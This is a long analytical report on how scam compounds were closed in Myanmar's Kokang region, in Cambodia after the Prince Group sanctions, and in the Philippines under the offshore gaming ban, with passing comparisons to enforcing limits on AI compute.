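Family members held public office and owned the businesses they were supposed to police. One of Bai's children was deputy director of the Kokang gaming commission and chaired a company with its own casino. Wei San headed the Border Guard Force and a group of companies that owned a luxury hotel and casino. Online scams spread along the border during the COVID-19 pandemic. The militia ran some scam centres itself and took a share of the profits from others, according to Crisis Group's *Scam Centres and Ceasefires* (2024).

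Like other Border Guard Forces, Kokang's was only partly under the army's command. After the 2021 coup, the army needed the force's 6,000 men to fight the MNDAA and hold trade routes to China. The families also donated money to the junta's projects. The army therefore had military and financial reasons to leave the families' businesses alone.

China's first attempt to deal with crime on this border had helped the families. In 2021 it ordered Chinese citizens in northern Myanmar to come home by 30 June or face penalties that could extend to their relatives. More than 40,000 left Wa State, an enclave controlled by another ethnic army, and its gambling towns emptied. Kokang's casino owners were ethnic Chinese and could serve Chinese customers without staff from China, so they expanded.

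### From requests to war

In May 2023, China's foreign minister, Qin Gang, visited the border, then met the junta's leader, Min Aung Hlaing, and afterwards publicly urged Myanmar to act against online fraud. China had still received no response by September, according to USIP. On 5 September, a Chinese deputy minister told Myanmar's police chief that China was starting a major crackdown and expected his help. China also invited prominent Kokang business figures to a trade fair on its soil on 1 October and arrested them there.

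On 20 October, guards at the Ming family's compound, Crouching Tiger Villa, reportedly opened fire on workers trying to escape and killed several Chinese citizens. Four undercover Chinese police officers were allegedly among the dead, but this claim is less certain than the shooting because Crisis Group traces it to a social media post by Hu Xijin, a former editor of a Chinese state newspaper.

A week later, on 27 October, the MNDAA and two allied ethnic armies, together known as the Three Brotherhood Alliance, attacked the junta's forces across northern Shan State. They called the offensive Operation 1027, after the date. They overran hundreds of junta posts and bases and cut the roads to China.

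China's minister of public security arrived in Myanmar's capital on 31 October, and Min Aung Hlaing soon promised to deal with the scam centres by the end of the year. On 12 November, China issued arrest warrants for the head of the Ming family, Ming Xuechang, and three of his relatives. Myanmar's army sent a large force after them and handed over the three relatives within four days. Myanmar's authorities said Ming had fatally shot himself, but the MNDAA said the army had executed him.

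By early December the MNDAA held most of Kokang and had surrounded Laukkaing, the main town. China hosted talks between the two sides in Kunming, where the MNDAA agreed not to attack Laukkaing for the moment. On 10 December, China issued warrants for ten more members of leading families, including Bai Suocheng. A second round of talks broke down, and the fighting resumed. On 4 January 2024 the army gave up its last base in Laukkaing and negotiated the withdrawal of almost 2,400 soldiers and their families. A ceasefire followed on 11 January, and on 30 January the junta handed ten Kokang leaders to China.

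Far more people were handed over to China than were named in the warrants. China counted 31,000 suspects handed over between September and late November 2023, the vast majority after the offensive began, according to ABC 17 News' *How online scam warlords have made China start to lose patience*. The total for 2023 was 41,000, and the Chinese embassy put it at 44,000 by the end of January 2024. These figures include handovers by the junta, its militias and several ethnic armies, so not everyone came from Kokang. Most were low-level scammers or trafficking victims whom the gangs had forced to work.

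### The Chinese trials

Chinese courts tried the families under a law that covers serious crimes that foreigners commit abroad against Chinese citizens. The table's Ming entries come from The Nation's *Death sentences for 11 Ming clan members over Myanmar scam empire* (2025) and The Independent's *China executes 11 members of mafia family that ran Myanmar scam centres* (2026). The Bai entries come mainly from *China executes four from Bai family criminal syndicate* (Evelyn, 2026), and those for Xu Faqi, another Kokang gang leader, from ECNS's *5 Myanmar gang members sentenced* (2026). The Wei entries come from *Chinese courts sentence three Myanmar-based Wei family crime group members to death* (Shen, 2026).

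| Group and date of verdict | Sentences | Money involved, in yuan | Deaths | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ming, September 2025 | 11 death, 5 suspended death, 11 life, 12 of 5 to 24 years | Over 10 billion | 14 | 11 executed in January 2026 |
| Bai, November 2025 | 5 death, among 21 defendants | Over 29 billion | 6 | 4 executed by early February 2026; 1 died of illness |
| Xu Faqi, January 2026 | 1 suspended death, 4 from 14 years to life | Over 1.1 billion | 1 | First verdict |
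| Wei, October 2026 | 3 death, 3 life, 55 from 3 years and 3 months to 24 years | Over 12.2 billion | 4 | First verdict |

A suspended death sentence normally becomes life imprisonment after two years. The three death sentences in the Wei case still need approval from China's Supreme People's Court, according to The Thaiger's *China hands death sentences to 3 Myanmar scam gang leaders*.

In most of the cases, the money figures include gambling as well as fraud. They measure the money that passed through the business, which could be much larger than the profit. Nearly everything known about the evidence comes from Chinese courts and state media. The authorities also used the Wei case for publicity. Legislators watched the verdicts, and a documentary showed one of the condemned men talking about a ritual killing.

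By the end of 2025, Chinese courts had sentenced more than 41,000 suspects whom China had brought back over fraud in northern Myanmar. Many workers in the scam compounds had been trafficked, so some of those convicted may have been victims of the gangs, though it is unclear how many.

### How far was China responsible?

China publicly announced its warrants and some of its demands. Its tolerance of the offensive can only be inferred, but the evidence is strong. China usually tries to prevent fighting on this border. In 2015, when the MNDAA tried to retake Kokang, tens of thousands of refugees fled into China and a stray air strike killed five people there. In 2023 Beijing called for a ceasefire, but its diplomats mostly pressed the junta to show restraint and hand over suspects. They pushed both sides to stop only once the rebels had most of what they wanted.

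Crisis Group also argues that China must have known about the plan months beforehand, because its ties with the MNDAA go back to the communist insurgency of the 1970s. Anonymous academics close to the Chinese government said in interviews that Beijing saw an advantage in letting the MNDAA take Kokang and then arranging a ceasefire. They may not have known what China's leaders had decided.

The evidence supports the claim that China could have tried to stop the rebels and chose not to. Crisis Group's *Fractured Heartland* (2025) goes further and says that China "greenlighted" the offensive, which suggests it gave permission in advance. Analysts quoted in Radio Free Asia's *What role did China play in a rebel group’s victory* speculated that the rebels had Chinese backing. But China brokered peace talks between the alliance and the junta in June 2023, which would have been odd if it had already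 settled on war. It may have changed its mind when the talks failed and the junta kept ignoring its requests.

The rebels had their own reasons to fight. In their statement of 27 October, they said they aimed to protect civilians, defend themselves, keep control of their territory and end military rule, as well as fight online fraud. Crisis Group thinks they almost certainly included the promise about fraud to please Beijing. The MNDAA had wanted Kokang back since 2009, long before the scams became a problem for China. In March 2017 its fighters raided three of Laukkaing's casinos, all linked to the rival militia, according to Frontier Myanmar's *The Kokang casino dream* (2021).

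China therefore removed a major obstacle to the war and influenced how it ended, but probably did not cause it. The December warrants were especially damaging to the junta because they named the people through whom it governed Kokang. The junta would lose the district if it surrendered them, but protecting them would anger China, and the MNDAA might catch them first. Crisis Group suggests that this dilemma may have contributed to the army's withdrawal.

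The junta's army moved against Ming Xuechang, a leader of its own militia, within days of a Chinese warrant. It could evidently have taken some action during the months when it did nothing, so its inaction looks more like complicity than inability. However, the militia was already losing a war by the time of the warrant and would have been harder to confront in the spring. Kokang had also never been under the central government's direct control, so arresting one family was much easier than closing every compound.

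### What it cost, and where the scams went

Closing the compounds this way meant accepting a war. Air strikes near Laukkaing on 23 December killed civilians, some of them Chinese, and a stray shell injured several people inside China on 3 January. The fighting also disrupted border trade worth nearly $4 billion a year. The offensive endangered captives in the compounds but also freed some of them. Within three weeks of the first attacks, more than 7,000 people had escaped from the compounds to China.

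China could not keep the war inside Kokang. The rebels' success encouraged resistance forces elsewhere to attack, and the alliance advanced into other towns. Crisis Group judged that the alliance's advance eventually threatened the junta's survival. China then intervened to stop the fighting. Myanmar's wider civil war has killed around 100,000 people and displaced more than 3.5 million since 2021, according to Reuters' *Myanmar military airstrike on village school kills at least 30 people* (2026). Most of these deaths and displacements had nothing to do with scams, and nobody can say how many would have happened without Operation 1027.

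USIP reported that hundreds of syndicate leaders fled, many of them to Karen State on the Thai border. There they opened a new group of compounds called Taichang Park in partnership with another militia allied to the army. They also began to traffic workers of other nationalities and to look for victims outside China, especially in the United States. This made sense because China had shown that it would pursue people who defrauded its citizens.

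Global Initiative, a research network on organised crime, expected the death sentences to push the business further towards foreign victims. Chinese police had already had to teach the public that "scamming foreigners is also a crime". But the move away from China was incomplete. In 2025 alone, China brought back more than 7,600 of its citizens from Myawaddy, the township that includes Shwe Kokko and KK Park, on suspicion of scams and online gambling. Those compounds were operating before Kokang fell, so exiles from Kokang explain only part of their growth.

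The shutdown may have reduced fraud against people in China. China's police say that telecom fraud cases fell year on year in every month from October 2025 to August 2026. But these declines began almost two years after the fall of Laukkaing, when China was also acting against gangs in other countries, so they are weak evidence of the shutdown's effect.

### Why the pressure worked

The junta could ignore China's requests as long as doing so had no consequences. This changed when it was losing territory to an army that China might be able to restrain. The junta also depended on China for trade and for protection at the UN Security Council. China's threat was effective because China only had to let the army go on fighting, rather than invade.

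Few governments that want to close a haven have an option like that. They would need a rebel army that is strong enough to capture the territory, wants it for its own reasons and will hand over the criminals afterwards. They would also need enough influence over both sides to arrange a ceasefire, and would have to tolerate refugees and stray shells on their own soil. Even then, the haven would pass to another armed group. The MNDAA has reason to keep scammers out while it depends on Chinese goodwill, but letting an armed group take over an illegal AI training site would be far riskier, because the group would capture the chips and perhaps the model.

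Pressure can work without a war where the host government is able to send in its police, as Laos did in the Golden Triangle zone. In Kokang the junta would have had to turn on its own militia, and it did so only when it was about to lose the district anyway. At Shwe Kokko the junta still needs the local militia, and China has no ally nearby comparable to the one it had in Kokang. The United States has no such ally near Shwe Kokko either, although the gangs that left Kokang now look for many of their victims in the United States.

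## What changed in Cambodia after the Prince Group sanctions?

Cambodia's government controls its own territory, so incapacity is a much weaker excuse there than in Myanmar. Scam compounds grew for years on land that no militia held. In October 2025 the United States and Britain sanctioned the tycoon Chen Zhi and his Prince Group. Over the next year Cambodia handed Chen to China, raided hundreds of sites and announced that the compounds were gone. But it did not prosecute two senators whom the United States had also sanctioned.

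### Chen Zhi and other protected businessmen

Chen was born in Fujian, China, moved to Cambodia in 2009 and became a citizen. His companies invested in property, a bank, supermarkets and an amusement park. In 2020 the king gave him a title similar to a lordship, and the prime minister, Hun Sen, made him an official adviser with the rank of minister, according to The Wall Street Journal's *How Cybercrime Became a Leading Industry in 'Scambodia'*. Chen was 32 at the time and spoke only basic Khmer. He had donated more than $18 million to the government, according to Asia Sentinel's *Under Pressure, Cambodia Cleans Out Cyberscam Compounds*. Hun Sen's son, Hun Manet, kept him as an adviser after becoming prime minister in 2023.

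There were warnings before the sanctions. In 2022 activists were taking calls from people who said gangs were forcing them to run scams in hotels, casinos and industrial parks that the United States alleges Prince Group operated. That year the FBI broke up a money-laundering network in New York and identified 259 Americans who had lost $18 million to scammers at Jin Bei, a hotel and casino group, according to the U.S. Treasury's *U.S. and U.K. Take Largest Action Ever Targeting Cybercriminal Networks*. The Treasury says Jin Bei belongs to Prince Group.

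Chen's advisory post shows that he had access to the country's leaders, but not that they protected him. Police conduct is better evidence of protection, though it concerns the whole industry. Activists and relatives of captive workers told The Wall Street Journal that they struggled to get police to intervene even when they supplied exact locations. When officers did enter a compound, they often freed only the people whose names they had and left hundreds or thousands of others behind, so being unable to find or enter the compound can't explain why they didn't free the rest.

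According to Asia Sentinel, the US State Department's 2025 report on human trafficking said senior officials and business elites were reportedly involved in the scams and profiting from them. For *Policies and Patterns* (2025), Jacob Sims, a visiting fellow at Harvard, interviewed 51 people and concluded that state institutions systematically protect the criminals. He argues that scam profits help the ruling Cambodian People's Party buy the loyalty of the security forces. *Transnational Organised Crime Meets Embedded Corruption* (Loughlin, 2024) similarly finds that illicit money is deeply embedded in the party's patronage system.

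The American aid agency USAID partly funded Sims's study. His interviewees included journalists, diplomats, campaigners and survivors, who probably knew more about the abuses than about decisions inside the government. Still, his account fits what the police did.

Other prominent businessmen besides Chen were also under suspicion. In September 2024 the United States sanctioned Ly Yong Phat, a senator whose company owned a casino resort on the Thai border. Forced workers from at least five countries reported beatings and electric shocks there, and at least two people jumped to their deaths. A year later the United States sanctioned Xu Aimin, a casino owner with a criminal conviction, whose company was building the tallest tower in Phnom Penh. Xu has since resigned as the company's chairman, and his successor says it has new owners and took no part in fraud.

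### The denials

Cambodian officials deny complicity. According to The Phnom Penh Post's *Cambodia rejects accusations of cybercrime collusion, calls it political plot*, the foreign ministry called the sanctions on Ly politically motivated, and the government called Sims's report politically motivated and unscientific. Hun Manet said in February 2026 that he had not known of the allegations against Chen until the United States announced them, and that Chen had been "just a businessman".

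The prime minister's claim is hard to believe because news organisations had published extensive reports linking Prince Group to the Jin Bei compounds. He may have heard the allegations and chosen not to look into them.

Prince Group says that Chen made his money legitimately and that neither he nor the group owned or operated buildings where scams took place. In November 2025 it called the American allegations "baseless" and said they appeared designed to justify taking its assets, according to The Straits Times' *Alleged scam kingpin Chen Zhi arrested, deported to China; Cambodian citizenship revoked*.

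According to the U.S. Treasury, the Cambodian government confirmed in a June 2025 press release that Prince owned the Jin Bei casino and that Chen was its chief executive. If the release was accurate, Prince Group can't plausibly deny any connection with the site, though this doesn't prove that Chen directed fraud there.

### How much do the scams earn?

Official statistics leave out illicit income, so researchers have to estimate it. The United States Institute of Peace's *Transnational Crime in Southeast Asia* (2024) put Cambodia's scam revenue at more than $12.5 billion a year. Sims gave a range of $12.5 billion to $19 billion. Estimates of this revenue as a share of GDP vary more than the revenue estimates themselves because they are based on different GDP figures.

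| Source | Scam revenue a year | Claimed share of GDP | GDP behind the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States Institute of Peace | Over $12.5 billion | Half | About $25 billion (implied) |
| Sims | $12.5–19 billion | Up to 60% | $32 billion (2022) |
| The Wall Street Journal | Up to $19 billion | Nearly 40% | About $48 billion (implied) |

The three sources are not independent. Sims belonged to the institute's study group, and the newspaper took its figure from an expert's report that appears to be his. Sims describes the range as a set of existing "formal estimates" that he says UN and American agencies have endorsed.

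Dividing the revenue by the workforce, which Sims puts at more than 150,000, gives a rough check. Each worker would bring in about $83,000 to $127,000 a year. The 259 Americans in the New York case lost an average of about $69,000, so each worker would need one or two such victims a year. That makes the revenue range plausible, but many victims lose less, and the workforce figure is an estimate.

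Comparing scam revenue with GDP is also misleading because GDP measures what a country produces, whereas scam revenue is money taken from victims, much of which may go to owners and money launderers abroad. A better comparison is with exports of garments and textiles, Cambodia's largest legal industry, which earned about $9.3 billion in 2022. Even the lowest estimate of scam revenue is higher. Officials who could protect the scams could therefore demand large payments for doing so.

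### The action of 14 October 2025

The U.S. Treasury sanctioned 146 targets linked to Prince Group, including Chen, his associates and 117 affiliated businesses, most of them offshore shell companies. It accused the group of running at least ten scam compounds. It also cut off Huione Group, a Cambodian financial conglomerate, from the American financial system. The Treasury said Huione had laundered at least $4 billion in illicit money since August 2021, though the crimes it itemised account for only $373 million.

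Federal prosecutors in Brooklyn published an indictment charging Chen with conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering. They alleged he kept ledgers of each compound's profits and discussed beating workers who caused trouble, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chairman of Prince Group Indicted for Operating Cambodian Forced Labor Scam Compounds*. They also said he and his executives used political influence in several countries and bribed officials to avoid police action. The alleged gifts included a yacht and watches worth millions of dollars, but the indictment names neither the recipients nor their countries, so it doesn't establish that Cambodian officials took bribes. No court has tested the charges.

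Prosecutors also claimed 127,271 bitcoin, then worth about $15 billion, which was the largest part of the action by value. They used civil forfeiture, which lets a government claim property as the proceeds of crime without first convicting its owner. The bitcoin was already in American custody, but the Justice Department did not explain how it had got the coins out of wallets to which Chen held the keys. Some of the money had passed through Prince Group's bitcoin-mining business.

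Britain sanctioned Chen, Prince Group and three related businesses on the same day, according to the UK government's *UK and US take joint action to disrupt major online fraud network*. Asian authorities followed within three weeks. The table converts the Asian amounts into US dollars at the exchange rate The Straits Times used.

| Date in 2025 | Place | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 14 October | Britain | Froze London property, including a £12 million mansion, a £100 million office building and 17 flats |
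| 30 October | Singapore | Seized over $117 million in assets, including six properties, a yacht and 11 vehicles |
| 4 November | Taiwan | Detained 25 people and seized about $143 million in assets |
| 4 November | Hong Kong | Froze about $353 million in assets |

Thailand and South Korea also acted against Chen. The Asian seizures were small compared with the bitcoin, but they showed that his money was no longer safe in the region's financial centres. Other wealthy Cambodians with property abroad had reason to worry about their own assets.

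In June 2026 the United States sanctioned another 35 targets, including Chen's alleged second-in-command, Hu Xiaowei, according to the U.S. Treasury's *Treasury Further Dismantles Overseas Scam Operations Targeting Americans*. The United States also proposed extending the ban on Huione to a company called H-Pay Service and any successor, because Huione was trying to get around the ban.

### Chen's arrest and the crackdown

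Cambodia at first defended itself against the sanctions, according to Global Initiative. In December it revoked Chen's citizenship, and on 6 January 2026 it arrested him and two other men and sent them to China at Beijing's request. The government said the arrests followed months of joint investigation with China. A Prince Group spokesman said Cambodia had held no formal proceedings before either extraditing Chen or revoking his citizenship.

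Within days, the gates were open at compounds that the United States had linked to Prince Group. A week later the authorities announced the arrest of Ly Kuong, another alleged compound owner, and workers began leaving other sites too. Thousands queued outside the Chinese and Indonesian embassies for help getting home. Police raided Golden Fortune, a compound near the Vietnamese border that Prince Group allegedly built. In March lawmakers unanimously passed a law that allows life sentences for people who run scams.

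On 28 August the government's anti-scam commission announced the "complete eradication" of large-scale scam operations. CNA's *Cambodia says it shut down over 700 cyberscam compounds* (2026) used the higher of two possible readings of the campaign. On the same day, Associated Press' *Cambodia claims it has wiped out online scam compounds* (2026) reported that police had investigated 793 suspected locations and raided 624. The Straits Times' *Cambodia wants to shed its scam image* and *Anti-scam action sees US$1b in Cambodia's Prince Group assets frozen* (2026) give later totals.

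| From July 2025 to | Locations investigated | Sites raided or closed | Cases sent to court | Suspects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 August 2026 | 793 | 624 | Not given | 3,477 in pre-trial detention |
| End of August 2026 | 832 | 663 | Nearly 450 | About 4,000 in those cases |
| End of September 2026 | 910 | Not given | 529 | 5,778 charged and detained |

The government counts only 86 of these sites as major compounds, so most of the others were presumably smaller premises. It has not published a full list of the sites, according to CNA's *Cambodia to target scam 'masterminds' as critics question crackdown's effectiveness* (2026), so even the lower count is hard to check. Police investigated another 78 locations in September, after the government had declared victory. The declaration covered only large operations, so the investigations do not contradict it, but some scammers had evidently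 stayed.

Other evidence suggests that the industry did shrink. Blue Dragon, a Vietnamese charity that helps trafficking victims and does not depend on police figures, told the Associated Press that calls from people in Cambodia had fallen drastically but had not stopped. Mark Taylor, who used to run an anti-trafficking programme in Cambodia, said there were credible signs that significant operations continued. He had backed Sims's study, so his criticism is not entirely independent of Sims's.

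In October, Cambodian courts froze nearly $1 billion of Prince Group assets, including buildings, casinos and thousands of properties. They also froze more than $300 million in bank accounts. Investigators had identified 198 companies linked to the group, and courts had issued 32 arrest warrants. Cambodia was asking Interpol to help find 29 people who had fled abroad. The freezes were not final, and the authorities were considering whether to place the property under temporary administration or transfer it permanently to the state.

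The freeze came a year after the American sanctions and nine months after Chen's arrest. The delay could reflect the size of the investigation, as officials said, but it also gave his associates time to move money. If the state takes the property, how much the public benefits will depend on who runs or buys the casinos.

### Tip-offs and missing prosecutions

Many scammers fled before the police arrived, apparently after tip-offs, according to an Agence France-Presse report cited by Asia Sentinel. Someone quoted in the report called the departures "anti-crime theater". Officials may have warned the scammers, but the criminals also had lookouts. *Cambodia Detains Over 1,300 in Massive Online Scam Crackdown* (2026), from the state news agency Agence Kampuchea Presse, reports that in June 2026 police arrested 16 members of a ring that photographed officers and warned scam bosses of raids. The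 agency does not blame any official, but both kinds of warning may have occurred. In January, the open gates and news of Chen's arrest would have been enough to warn scammers without a tip-off.

Few powerful Cambodians have faced charges. In April 2026, the United States sanctioned a second senator, Kok An, along with 28 people and entities tied to him. It accused his network of running scam centres from casinos and office parks. Cambodia has not prosecuted him or Ly Yong Phat, the first senator sanctioned. Both remain in the senate, which Hun Sen now presides over.

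In September, members of the US Congress asked for 26 more people to be investigated and sanctioned. They included a cousin of the prime minister, a deputy police chief who is Hun Sen's son-in-law, and the interior minister, Sar Sokha. These are allegations, not findings of guilt, but they are awkward for the anti-scam campaign because Sar Sokha is the minister responsible for the police.

Chhay Sinarith, the senior minister in charge of the campaign, says Cambodia is investigating "masterminds" within the country but won't name them. Legal action against any mastermind, owner or protector "requires time and also it requires evidence", he said in AsiaOne's *Cambodia to target scam 'masterminds' as critics question crackdown's effectiveness* (2026). Foreign sanctions are not proof, so this is a reasonable answer for a few months, but it becomes less convincing with time. Ly has been under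 sanctions for two years, and Cambodia gathered enough evidence to charge thousands of less important suspects in little more than a year.

Officials have also struggled to explain how they missed the compounds. In September they showed journalists three emptied sites near the Vietnamese border, the largest of which had housed as many as 30,000 people. The acting governor of Kandal province, where one of the sites stood, denied turning a blind eye and called scams a global issue. But he acknowledged that local people had sold the operators property, goods and services, which makes it hard to believe that the provincial authorities did not know about the site.

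Sims repeated his criticism in a September 2026 report, writing that the pressure had done little to disturb the political arrangements that made the scams possible. His 2025 study had described "show crackdowns", and Jönsson (2026), introducing an interview with Sims, suggests that the campaign might be an elaborate way to hide the regime's complicity. The number of closed sites and detained suspects makes it hard to dismiss the campaign as only a show. But even a real campaign could protect officials if it removed the people who might testify against them.

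### Thai soldiers at O'Smach

Thailand's role was unusual because its soldiers entered a scam compound in O'Smach, Cambodia, during a border conflict between the two countries. A photograph published by the Associated Press shows them inspecting a workstation there on 7 April 2026, but it doesn't establish how they got there, whether they had attacked the compound or how Thailand justified their presence.

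The justification matters because an army could enter such a building to fight enemy troops, to stop fraud, or both. Entering to fight enemy troops would be part of an ordinary armed conflict. It would set a legal precedent for using force against a criminal haven only if the army was there to stop fraud. The closure of a compound with Thai soldiers inside it is also poor evidence of what Cambodian police were willing to do.

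### Which pressure mattered?

American pressure probably started the crackdown, though it had failed before. When the US sanctioned Ly in 2024, Cambodia's foreign ministry protested and no prosecution followed. The action against Prince Group was far larger and came with an indictment, a $15 billion forfeiture claim and British support. It also gave other governments a reason to look for Chen's assets in their own banks.

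China had more influence than the United States over how Chen's case ended. The United States had charged him first, but China asked for him and got him. Beijing had demanded less of Cambodia before 2025. The United States Institute of Peace found that China ignored lucrative crime in countries such as Cambodia in return for political support. Sims thought Western diplomats had also held back, to keep their influence in Phnom Penh. Global Initiative believes international anger over Prince Group forced China to press Cambodia harder. If so, the American action worked partly by changing China's behaviour.

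The order of events supports this account but does not prove it. Cambodia said its joint investigation with China had lasted months. If it began before October, Chinese pressure was more independent of the sanctions than Global Initiative suggests. China had also just tried the families from Kokang, so it had its own reasons to turn to Cambodia.

Sending Chen to China may also have suited Cambodia's leaders. An American trial could have made public who received the watches and the yacht, whereas most information about China's scam trials comes from its courts and state media. There is no direct evidence that this influenced the decision. Cambodia might have sent him to China anyway, because he was born in China and the country is one of Cambodia's closest allies in the region.

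South Korea joined the asset seizures, sanctions and travel bans. Hun Sen assured South Korea's new ambassador on 29 January that Cambodia would not be a safe haven for criminals, but by then Chen was already in China. South Korean pressure may have helped, but there is little evidence that it was decisive. Cambodia has not acted on Thailand's arrest warrant for Ly. Because the two countries were in conflict, handing over Ly, a senator, would have been politically difficult even if the Cambodian government had wanted to do it.

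Cambodia's leaders had economic reasons to act too. Hun Manet said the country's reputation for scams had hurt the legal economy, and ticket sales at its ancient Khmer monuments were less than half their pre-pandemic level. But Cambodia had had that reputation for years before the crackdown, so the economic reasons were probably not enough by themselves.

By pressing Cambodia, Washington also risked damaging relations between the two countries. It had been trying to improve them to weaken China's influence in Cambodia, Toh writes in *US Cyberscam Crackdown May End Cambodian Honeymoon*. A Malaysian analyst told Toh that the harm from the scams must have outweighed that aim. If so, American pressure could ease when losses from the scams fall or the rivalry with China becomes more important.

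The pressure worked, but Cambodia did not arrest Chen until 84 days after the sanctions. In that time, the 4,000 H100s in the earlier example could perform about 14 times as many operations as the MIRI draft allows.

### More than one man, but not the protectors

Cambodia also extradited Li Xiong, another influential businessman it had protected, arrested Ly Kuong and emptied dozens of large compounds. The speed of the change is strong evidence that the police already had the means to act and could enter the sites, but their superiors lacked the will. Complicity therefore explains the earlier inaction better than incapacity does, whether the leaders profited personally or only tolerated officials who did.

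On Healey's scale, attacks from the protected compounds were at least state-ignored before October 2025, and closer to state-shaped if officials sold protection. The government has since moved towards prohibiting the attacks, but the scale has no category for a state that closes the sites and spares the people accused of protecting them. The government's will to act is easier to judge separately for each group. It became strong against foreign workers and managers and adequate against a few naturalised businessmen, but remains weak against senators and relatives of the ruling family.

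An earlier crackdown is a reason to doubt that the change will last. In 2019 Hun Sen banned online gambling, apparently under Chinese pressure, and an estimated 450,000 Chinese people had left the country by 2020. Criminals later turned empty casinos and hotels into scam compounds. In September 2026 the buildings on the media tour were also empty, and largely as their occupants had left them.

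## What did the Philippine ban on offshore gaming achieve?

Some scam compounds in the Philippines developed within a state-licensed industry of Philippine offshore gaming operators (POGOs), which ran online casinos and betting sites for customers abroad. The government closed the licensed industry at the end of 2024, but in November 2026 police were still finding sites where more than a hundred foreigners worked under guard.

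### How the licences worked

The state-owned Philippine Amusement and Gaming Corporation (PAGCOR) both runs and regulates casinos. Offshore gaming firms had operated in Manila since 2003, and PAGCOR began processing licences for them in 2016, partly to raise its own revenue. Offshore gaming sites flourished under President Rodrigo Duterte once PAGCOR could license them nationwide, according to TRT World's *Chinese woman who faked nationality to become mayor in Philippines jailed*.

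Operators needed a licence, and so did the companies that supplied them with software, IT support or live video of card dealers. Some special economic zones and freeports could issue their own licences, as Malacañan Palace's *Executive Order No. 74* (2024) sets out.

PAGCOR's licensees had to turn away Filipinos and anyone in a country where offshore gambling was illegal. Yet many of their customers were in China, where gambling is prohibited, according to *China thanks Philippines for help in repatriating over 100 POGO-linked suspects* (2026), so PAGCOR was licensing a business that depended heavily on customers its own rules excluded. In August 2019 Xi Jinping asked Duterte to ban online gambling. Duterte refused, saying that the industry helped the economy and that many people would lose their jobs. The Philippine government was complicit at least in the illegal gambling in China, because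 it knew about it and chose to keep the income.

That income was modest. In 2019 the state collected about 14.4 billion pesos in fees and taxes from the industry, which contributed 0.67% of GDP. Licence fees made up less than 6% of PAGCOR's income. The table, based mainly on PAGCOR's figures, shows how far the industry had shrunk before the ban. The company counts may cover different kinds of firm.

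| Period | Licensed companies | Licence fees | Workers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | Almost 300 | 7 billion pesos | About 121,000 (March 2020) |
| 2023 | About 75 | 5.2 billion pesos | About 49,000 |
| Third quarter of 2024 | 54 | Not given | About 49,000, of whom 28,000 were Filipino |

A licence gave a company an innocent explanation for suspicious sights such as a walled site full of foreign workers and computers. It also helped the company get work visas for those workers. But it revealed little about who owned the business. Of 60 operators counted in 2019, 43 had registered in the British Virgin Islands and only 15 with the Philippine tax authority. At least 200 other operators were thought to be working without a licence in 2020, and from the outside they looked much like the licensed ones.

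Police recorded 4,355 victims of POGO-related crime between January 2017 and June 2023, all but 316 of them in the first half of 2023. Police raided three large hubs that year and rescued almost 5,000 people, so most of the increase probably came from police starting to look for victims rather than from a sudden rise in abuse.

### The Bamban compound and its mayor

The best-known compound stood beside the town hall in Bamban, north of Manila. It covered almost eight hectares and had 36 buildings, including offices, dormitories and villas. In late 2020 the municipal council approved an operator there, Hongsheng Gaming Technology, after a local businesswoman, Alice Guo, applied on its behalf. Guo became mayor in 2022.

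Police raided the site in February 2023 over an alleged cryptocurrency scam and held as many as 851 workers. PAGCOR ordered Hongsheng to stop gaming that July, but the hub kept operating under a new name, Zun Yuan Technology. In March 2024 a Vietnamese worker escaped and called the police, who raided the site again and found more than 700 people. Their bosses had forced hundreds of them to run scams under threat of torture, according to TRT World.

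Senators then questioned Guo in televised hearings and found gaps in her account of her birth, schooling and family. The National Bureau of Investigation matched her fingerprints to those of a Chinese citizen named Guo Hua Ping (MGR Online, *สุดอึ้ง! โมเดลลูกจีนทิพย์ทุนเทา สู่เก้าอี้นักการเมืองระดับชาติ มีอยู่จริงที่ฟิลิปปินส์*). A Manila court ruled in June 2025 that she had never been eligible to be mayor because she was a Chinese citizen.

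Guo had helped found Baofu Land Development, which owned the land, but said she sold her shares when she entered politics. Interior department investigators concluded that she still had an interest in Baofu while she was mayor. They also found that the hub had kept its municipal business permit after the first raid, even though it did not comply with the fire code. The ombudsman, who disciplines officials, dismissed her in August 2024. She had already fled, and Indonesian police arrested her that September.

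In November 2025 a court in Pasig, part of Metro Manila, convicted Guo and seven of her 15 co-accused of human trafficking and sentenced all eight to life in prison. Guo was linked to Zun Yuan through Baofu, which had rented space to it, according to Cebu Daily News' *Alice Guo jailed for life on human trafficking charges*. Three of the accused were still at large, including a former government official who had represented Zun Yuan.

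The court also confiscated the compound, worth 6 billion pesos (roughly $100 million). Daily Tribune's *Alice Guo faces three new graft charges* (2026) reports that another court issued a warrant in August 2026 for Guo and 11 others in three corruption cases. She remains in prison. In October an appeal court refused to reopen her petition for release but said she could separately challenge the attempt to deport her, according to Daily Tribune's *CA rejects Alice Guo's bid to overturn habeas corpus ruling* (2026).

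Manila could remove a complicit mayor without fighting a militia, and it did so five months after the second raid. But local complicity does not explain why the site did not stay closed the previous year. National police had already been inside the compound and the national regulator had ordered the operator to stop, but neither made sure the site remained shut.

A hub in Porac, in the neighbouring province of Pampanga, had a similar history. Police raided and closed it in September 2022, but it reopened without a permit and they raided it again in June 2024. Officers caught 157 foreigners leaving before the search, and Senator Risa Hontiveros suspected a tip-off. The ombudsman later dismissed Porac's mayor, Jaime Capil, for gross neglect of duty. The Court of Appeals upheld the dismissal in December 2025, according to SunStar's *CA affirms Ombudsman order dismissing Capil*. Capil denied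 taking part in the business, which would have been a more serious finding than gross neglect.

### From announcement to statute

Duterte's successor, Ferdinand Marcos Jr., announced the ban in his annual address to Congress on 22 July 2024. His executive order of 5 November stopped all new licences and renewals and gave every licensed operator until 31 December to close.

The order cited a finance department study, which estimated that the industry cost the country about 266 billion pesos a year and brought in about 166 billion. The estimated cost included foreign investment lost through damage to the country's reputation. That loss is hard to measure, so the study is better evidence of the government's reasoning than of the industry's exact net cost.

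Marcos or any later president could have revoked his order. The Anti-POGO Act, which Marcos signed on 23 October 2025, made the ban permanent, according to Cabato's *Marcos signs law making Pogo ban permanent*. Only Congress can repeal the Act, which also took away the power of PAGCOR and the economic zones to license offshore gaming.

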